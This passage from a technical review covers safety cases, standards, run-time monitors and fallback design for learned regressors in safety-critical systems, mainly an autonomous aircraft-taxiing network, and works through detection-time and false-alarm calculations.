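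For cameras, the equivalent is to calculate how a physical change alters every pixel. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) does this for changes in camera position and angle, using the geometric relation between two views of a flat surface. It calculates proven limits for each pixel, which a verification tool can use as its input set. The input set can still be tiny. One problem set in the 2026 competition covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025°, so a knock that visibly tilts the camera is far outside the range it covers.

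Fog and dusk are harder to encode because no simple formula gives all the images they can produce. A generator can supply such a formula, as in the taxiing problem, but the proof still depends on statistical evidence from tests showing that the generator's images resemble real ones.

According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), European and American aviation regulators ask in their initial guidance for both quantifiable bounds on generalisation and evidence of stable behaviour throughout the operational design domain. A developer can combine tests and proofs by counting a test case as an exceedance if any reading within the assumed sensor error would push the prediction past the limit. A complete solver checks each independent test case for such a reading. If it finds none in 30,000 cases, the developer can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases from the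 tested conditions are exceedances.

For a network as small as the fuel-injection sensor, checking 30,000 cases would take eight to ten hours at the speed Wong and colleagues report. Collecting the cases would probably take much longer. With their 1,000 test examples, the upper bound would be 0.3% even if every example passed.

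## Safety arguments, standards and fallback

A safety case combines test results, proofs and monitors into one argument that a system is safe. Hodge and colleagues describe it as documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments, and say it needs approval before deployment and maintenance afterwards. The argument starts from a hazard and works down to claims small enough for evidence to support directly. For an aircraft that must follow the runway centreline, Asaadi and colleagues derive a limit on its sideways offset, then use that limit to derive a claim about the accuracy of the network that estimates the offset.

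If an assumption at one level is false, every claim above it is unsupported, even when the test results are correct. A developer should therefore write the assumptions next to the claims.

### A safety case for runway tracking

| Step | Claim | Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline will not leave the runway | The pavement is as wide and grips as well as expected | Ice, or a narrower taxiway |
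| Error limit | Errors of up to 0.8 m and 1° keep the aircraft within 1.5 m | Speed, steering and delays match the model of the loop | Camera images that arrive late |
| Operational design domain | The system runs only in daylight on dry runways | These two conditions cover everything that affects the error | The aircraft's own shadow |
| Sensor | The camera is clean and points in the calibrated direction | Inspection finds any change before the next run | A knock during a run |
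| Test evidence | Errors exceed the limit in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs | Test runs are independent and resemble those in use | A new airport or season |
| Monitor | Sensor faults and conditions outside the domain raise an alarm | Harmful changes alter the quantities that the monitor checks | A slow drift |
| Fallback | The aircraft stops on the runway after an alarm | There is enough time, and stopping needs nothing that has failed | A sudden fault at a large heading angle |

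*An illustrative safety case, using the error limit from TaxiNet's steering law and 30,000 independent test runs without an exceedance.*

Suppose a knock turns the camera by 1°. If the network treats the whole turn as a change of heading, its heading estimate is always wrong by 1°, and the aircraft settles 0.59 m from the line. That is within Boeing's limit, but the 1° error takes up the entire allowance for heading error, so any ordinary error in the same direction breaks the limit. The 30,000 test runs don't cover this case because the camera pointed the right way in all of them.

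In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose a systematic way to handle the assumptions behind a safety proof. A developer lists the assumptions and works out how breaking each one could cause harm. During operation, a monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it still holds. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, where the proof assumes that errors in the vehicle's estimated distance and heading relative to the pipe are bounded.

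Some assumptions matter only part of the time. The assumption that the vehicle never misses an obstacle is irrelevant once it has detected one, and the assumption that it raises no false detections is irrelevant when it has detected nothing. (The formula printed in the paper has these two the wrong way round, which is a good reason to have someone else review a safety case.)

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the assumptions are independent, but a dirty lens can break several at once. A simple bound doesn't require independence. If seven assumptions each hold with 99% probability, all seven hold with a probability of at least $1-7\times0.01=93\%$. Breaking an assumption doesn't always cause harm, so the true probability of safety may be higher. The bound depends on the accuracy of the seven estimates, and Ruchkin and colleagues present a plan without test results.

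### Standards and guidance in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper. The second issue covers systems that assist a human (Level 1) or work in a team with one (Level 2), and its use cases include an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive or detailed guidance.

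EASA is developing formal rules for AI in aviation. It published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech civil aviation authority's notice, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the section of the EU's AI Act on high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step of a longer rulemaking task, with three months for public comment. EASA's page still presented it as a proposal in June 2026.

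SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint aviation standard, ARP6983/ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their committee's presentation to the US aviation regulator, describes the seventh draft. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and supporting information and use cases as due in mid-2027.

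For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that has no fault but whose design or sensing is inadequate for the situation, such as a working camera misled by glare. A broken camera falls under ISO 26262, the older functional-safety standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI components in vehicles. AMLAS, a method from the University of York rather than a standard, guides a developer through scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each of these six stages produces part of the safety case.

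| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published, but not definitive guidance |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, as of June 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | International standard, published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification, published in 2024 |
| AMLAS | Research method, published in 2021 |

The aviation draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change after deployment, a group that includes most learned regressors. Developers must still do the usual hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if that assessment requires an assurance level above C. The levels run from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. A regressor whose errors could destroy an aircraft would therefore be outside the standard unless an independent monitor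 and fallback make safety depend less on it.

### Requirements without numerical limits

These documents give much more detail about what a developer has to show than about how good the result has to be. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate that the evidence completely covers the operational design domain, with no critical gaps. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that developers get no further guidance on how to define the domain.

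The definition of coverage determines whether complete coverage is possible. Suppose a developer describes the domain by ten conditions, such as sun height and runway wetness, with five levels each. This gives 9.8 million combinations, and 30,000 test runs can cover at most 0.3% of them. If coverage instead requires that every pair of levels from different conditions occurs together, the domain has only 1,125 pairs, and each run covers 45. Random runs would cover each pair about 1,200 times. The developer could then call the coverage complete, although more than 99% of the full combinations would remain untested.

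EASA's concept paper lists data completeness and representativeness, robustness, and the absence of unintended behaviour among the challenges it addresses. Hodge and colleagues similarly expect a safety argument to show that the data are complete, robust, accurate and balanced. According to Torens and Gupta (2025), certification guidance requires monitoring environmental conditions during operation and checking that they match the training distribution. Earlier examples showed that such a check can pass a harmful input and reject a harmless one.

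The lack of numerical limits is clearest in a list of objectives from EASA's 2021 guidance, reproduced in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024). One objective is to "provide quantifiable generalization guarantees" and another is to define metrics for performance and reliability, but none gives a permitted error or exceedance rate. The draft aviation standard takes a similar approach, deriving performance and data quality requirements from the system level. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 also leave the developer to justify what level of risk is acceptable.

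This is reasonable because no single limit could suit both a position in metres and a heart volume in millilitres. However, it also means that two developers can meet the same objective with very different evidence. A regulator can reduce the difference by asking each developer how they derived each number from the hazard, for example how they got from 1.5 m on the runway to 0.8 m in the estimate.

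### The National Academies' conclusions

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because training minimises average error, which sacrifices accuracy on rare cases, and because nothing guarantees consistent performance across all operating conditions. It calls for components that maintain a verified accuracy throughout their operational domain.

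Its main proposal is to divide the domain into scenarios, set an accuracy target for each, and collect data until the component meets every target. A team separate from the developers should write its own data requirements and collect its own test data. Components should also report calibrated uncertainty, and the system should respond to it by slowing down or gathering more information.

The report also acknowledges a limit of its approach. A developer can estimate how well a monitor detects novel inputs by holding some back from training, but the estimate assumes that those inputs resemble the novel ones the system will meet later, which nobody can check before deployment. A monitor that judges whether the system is inside its operational domain has the same weakness, and if it relies on a learned component, it also inherits that component's errors.

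The report's claim that formal methods don't scale to large, deep networks needs qualification, because a tool in the 2026 verification competition proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters. Those proofs covered small, precisely defined changes, so the report is still right on the broader point that developers depend mainly on tests for fog, dusk and unfamiliar runways.

### NASA's study of a centreline tracker

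He and Schumann applied EASA's 2021 objectives to a system much like TaxiNet. The designers supplied two trained networks, which He and Schumann tested in a flight simulator.

A full simulated run down the runway takes about three minutes, so 30,000 runs would take about two months. The SYSAI tool (He and Schumann) needs fewer runs because it selects each test case using the earlier results. It fits a statistical model to those results, finds where the model is least certain or closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and runs the next simulation there. This maps the boundary in few runs, but they aren't a random sample of normal operation, so their failure rate doesn't estimate the exceedance rate. A developer needs separate random runs for that.

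The first network was accurate overall, with a small bias on one side of the runway. The second did better on that side but had large errors far out on the other. Both worked well enough in the control loop. SYSAI also mapped the starting positions and headings from which the aircraft would stray more than 40 feet (12 m) from the line. That limit is eight times Boeing's 1.5 m, so a run that succeeds here could still fail Boeing's requirement.

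The analysed network, trained only on images from 9 am, performed satisfactorily in the morning, better around noon and worse after 2 pm, when the aircraft's shadow appeared on the runway. From this finding, He and Schumann derived a rule that the system may operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm, which still allows half an hour of operation after the decline begins. The rule also relies on clock time, which is a poor substitute for the sun's position because the shadow at 2 pm depends on the season and the direction of the runway.

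They then simulated dirt on the lens as a black patch. The first network performed very well with the patch in most positions but failed in a few. The second was worse overall but less sensitive to the patch.

The run-time monitor combines these results with other rules, including checks that the image isn't too dark or blurred, that the network's outputs don't freeze or jump, and that the aircraft doesn't keep heading outward near the edge of the runway. If dirt appears where the first network is weak, the monitor switches to the second. If neither network is suitable, it switches to a conventional fallback, following ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for run-time assurance.

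| EASA objective (2021) | What the study contributes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the input space and operating parameters | Shows which runway positions the training images cover | Whether that coverage is enough |
| Evaluate the trained model | Compares both networks' estimates with the true offset | Exceedance rates for each condition |
| Give quantifiable generalisation guarantees | Maps safe starting positions and times of day | Confidence that the map holds on a real runway |
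| Establish means of reducing risk | Specifies a monitor, a switch and a fallback | False-alarm rate, detection delay and the design of the fallback |

He and Schumann connect the monitor to the last objective themselves, but the other pairings are an interpretation. They don't publish the monitor's thresholds, so nobody else can calculate its false-alarm rate.

The study also applies the guidance beyond its scope. The 2021 document covers Level 1 systems, which He and Schumann interpret as the lowest level of driving automation. But EASA's Level 1 means assistance to a human, which does not include an aircraft taxiing without a pilot. The study is therefore better evidence of how to gather material for a safety case than of what EASA would accept for this aircraft.

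### Turning evidence into a number

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* combines weak signs of trouble into one probability, calculated during each run, that the aircraft's true position is within 2 m of the centreline. It calls this probability an assurance measure. A monitor that checks fixed rules doesn't combine these signs.

The calculation uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how several uncertain quantities affect each other over time. It divides the runway's width into nine intervals, seven of them within 2 m of the line, and estimates the probability that the aircraft is in each. The estimate depends on the previous position, the taxiing network's outputs, the current image and a flag for unusual images. The model also predicts the aircraft's position about two seconds ahead, in six steps of 0.33 seconds. The researchers based this period on the time the aircraft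 would take to leave the runway after passing the 2 m limit.

If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim that taxiing is safe no longer holds. The system converts this probability into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

In simulations under an overcast sky, a taxiing network trained on clear weather recognised only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was outside the limit. The assurance measure recognised 99% of them, but it also rejected 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was inside the limit. In clear weather shortly before noon, the measure recognised 80% of the violations, compared with 20% for the network, and rejected 2% of the safe cases. These are large improvements, but the researchers built the measure from about 37,000 simulated images and tested it in the same simulator. The measure also uses the same camera as the network.

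Stopping at a 30% probability of violation is the best rule if a missed violation is $0.7/0.3\approx2.3$ times as bad as an unnecessary stop. That ratio would be far too low if every violation led to an accident, but an aircraft 2 m from the line is usually still on the runway. The researchers set the threshold by engineering judgement, to balance safety against stopping too often.

The threshold can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. According to the paper, the model gives a uniform distribution for these. If that means equal probability for all nine intervals, the two outer ones have a combined probability of $2/9\approx22\%$, which is below the 30% threshold. The aircraft would continue even though the model's output gave no indication of the aircraft's position. A developer can prevent this by treating an unusually flat distribution as a separate reason to stop.

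### Choosing a fallback

When the monitor rejects an estimate, something else has to control the system. Every fallback depends on information or equipment that may also have failed.

| Fallback | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler, verified controller | A valid estimate of position | Useless if that estimate comes from the rejected regressor |
| Another sensor | Enough accuracy, and independence from the first | Fog or darkness may affect both |
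| Estimator that coasts | A good last position, with speed and turning rate | Its error grows with time |
| Stop | Working brakes and a safe place to stop | Unavailable in flight and dangerous in traffic |
| Human | An alert person with a clear view and enough time | Slow, especially after a long period without alarms |

Coasting means calculating the position from the last accepted estimate and the vehicle's own motion. Suppose the initial heading is wrong by $\delta$ and the turn-rate sensor has a constant bias $b$, both in radians. At speed $v$, the sideways error after $t$ seconds is about

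$$v\,\delta\,t+\tfrac12\,v\,b\,t^2.$$

For an aircraft at 5 m/s with a heading error of 1° and a bias of 0.1° per second, this reaches 0.8 m after about seven seconds. The system then needs another fallback. The calculation assumes the starting position was correct. If the monitor took four seconds to detect the fault, the last few estimates were already wrong, so the system has to store earlier ones and start from those.

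### Detection, switching and time to harm

A fallback works only if

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{switch}}<t_{\text{harm}},$$

where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the fault until it is too late for the fallback to prevent harm. For a fallback that brakes, this point comes before the aircraft reaches the edge of the runway. Suppose the aircraft is a distance $m$ from the edge, moves at speed $v$ with a heading angle $\theta$ away from the centreline, and can brake at a rate $a$. It needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so

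$$t_{\text{harm}}=\frac{m}{v\sin\theta}-\frac{v}{2a}.$$

| Heading angle | Time to the edge without braking | Time for detection and switching |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 48.7 s | 47.0 s |
| 5° | 19.5 s | 17.8 s |
| 10° | 9.8 s | 8.1 s |
| 20° | 5.0 s | 3.3 s |

*For an aircraft at 5 m/s, 8.5 m from the edge, that brakes at 1.5 m/s².*

A rule that waits for 37 alarms in a row takes 3.7 seconds, which is soon enough at 10° but too late at 20°. In one version of TaxiNet, which limits steering to 12°, a wrong estimate can turn the aircraft by 20° in less than two seconds. Recency prediction needs at least 13 taxi runs, so it can't trigger this kind of fallback, but it is useful for scheduling maintenance.

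In He and Schumann's example, one of their monitor's rules allows the aircraft to head outward near the edge for ten seconds. At 5 m/s and 10° outward, the aircraft moves 8.7 m sideways in that time. The rule also uses the network's own estimates of offset and heading, so it may never trigger if those are wrong.

At 20°, halving the speed to 2.5 m/s increases the time for detection and switching from 3.3 to 9.1 seconds. This is a measurable benefit of following the National Academies' advice to respond to uncertainty with caution. A system can also slow down on weaker evidence than it would need for a full stop.

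Humans rarely react quickly enough to the fastest faults. If a supervisor takes five seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and brake, the aircraft at 20° has already reached the edge. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system also concerns late warnings.

### Hazards that the fallback creates

A false alarm adds risk when the fallback is itself risky. An aircraft that stops on an active runway blocks the next landing, and a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. In the earlier example with independent inputs, requiring three alarms in a row still gave 4.3 false warnings an hour. At that rate, about one in five three-minute taxi runs would end in an unnecessary stop. Operators who see this many false alarms are likely to start ignoring alarms or turn the monitor off.

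Switching can also be hazardous. If the monitor's score stays near its threshold, control may pass back and forth between the regressor and the fallback, with a jolt each time. He and Schumann limit how often control can switch and make the handover gradual to avoid abrupt changes. However, a gradual handover makes switching take longer, and the rejected estimate still has some influence on the steering until the handover is complete.

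A shared cause of failure can make a regressor and its fallback much more likely to fail together. Suppose each fails in 1 of 1,000 runs. If the failures are independent, both fail in one run in a million. But if 5% of the regressor's failures come from something that also disables the fallback, such as a power fault or a blocked camera, both fail in about 51 runs per million. Making the fallback itself more reliable would hardly change that number, because the shared cause accounts for 50 of the 51.

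The two networks in the NASA study share a camera, so switching between them helps with a patch of dirt but not with a failed camera or thick fog. The monitor can also depend on the sensor that failed. If 1 run in 1,000 has a dangerous error, a monitor that catches 90% of these errors and a fallback that then works 99% of the time leave about 1.1 dangerous runs in 10,000. If the monitor catches only 48% of the errors, as the three combined monitors did on images from landing aircraft, about 5.2 runs in 10,000 remain dangerous.

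### Recalibration, retraining and new evidence

A deployed regressor needs maintenance because sensors age and conditions change. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what to do immediately after an alarm, how to assess its effect and how to correct the cause. For systems that will keep operating in new situations, the National Academies describe a longer cycle in which developers identify what is new, collect data on it and retrain the model.

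Each correction can invalidate part of the safety case. The draft aviation standard rules out learning during operation, and its committee treats a deployed model as software that either qualifies or doesn't, so a retrained model is a new version that has to qualify again. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* likewise recommends updating the written argument at defined points between missions, even though the assurance measure changes during each run.

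| Change | What the developer has to show again |
|---|---|
| Sensor recalibrated or replaced | Its readings match those in the training data, and the monitor's thresholds still fit |
| Prediction intervals recalibrated | Coverage in each condition, and a controller that can work with the new widths |
| Model retrained | Exceedance rates in every condition, any proofs, and behaviour in the control loop |
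| Monitor threshold changed | False-alarm rate, share of exceedances caught and detection delay |
| Operational design domain widened | Hazards, data, tests, monitor and fallback for the new conditions |
| Speed or controller changed | The error limit and the time to harm |

Recalibrating a sensor can cause an error in the model's output. Suppose sensor $a$ read 0.3 too high when the developer collected the training data, and training compensated for the offset. After a technician corrects the sensor, its readings drop by 0.3, and the output of a model with the weights of $5a-4b$ is 1.5 too low. The maintenance record therefore has to include the calibration used to train each version of the model.

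Retraining is usually the wrong response to a drifting sensor, because the new model fits the sensor's current error and becomes wrong again as the drift continues or when someone repairs the sensor. Retraining is more appropriate when the relation between input and target has really changed, as with a worn fuel injector that nobody intends to replace.

A retrained network needs to be tested on more than the condition that prompted the retraining. In Fremont and colleagues' work on TaxiNet, for example, adding training images of the runway intersection lowered one network's overall pass rate. Retraining also changes the network's internal features, so a monitor that measures distances between features needs new reference values and a new threshold.

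Repeating all the tests is slow because each condition needs another 250 hours of taxiing on fresh test cases. Until a new version passes, the operator can narrow the operational design domain, for example by ending operations before the shadow appears. This restriction takes effect at once, but it works only for conditions that the system or its operator can recognise without relying on the faulty estimate.
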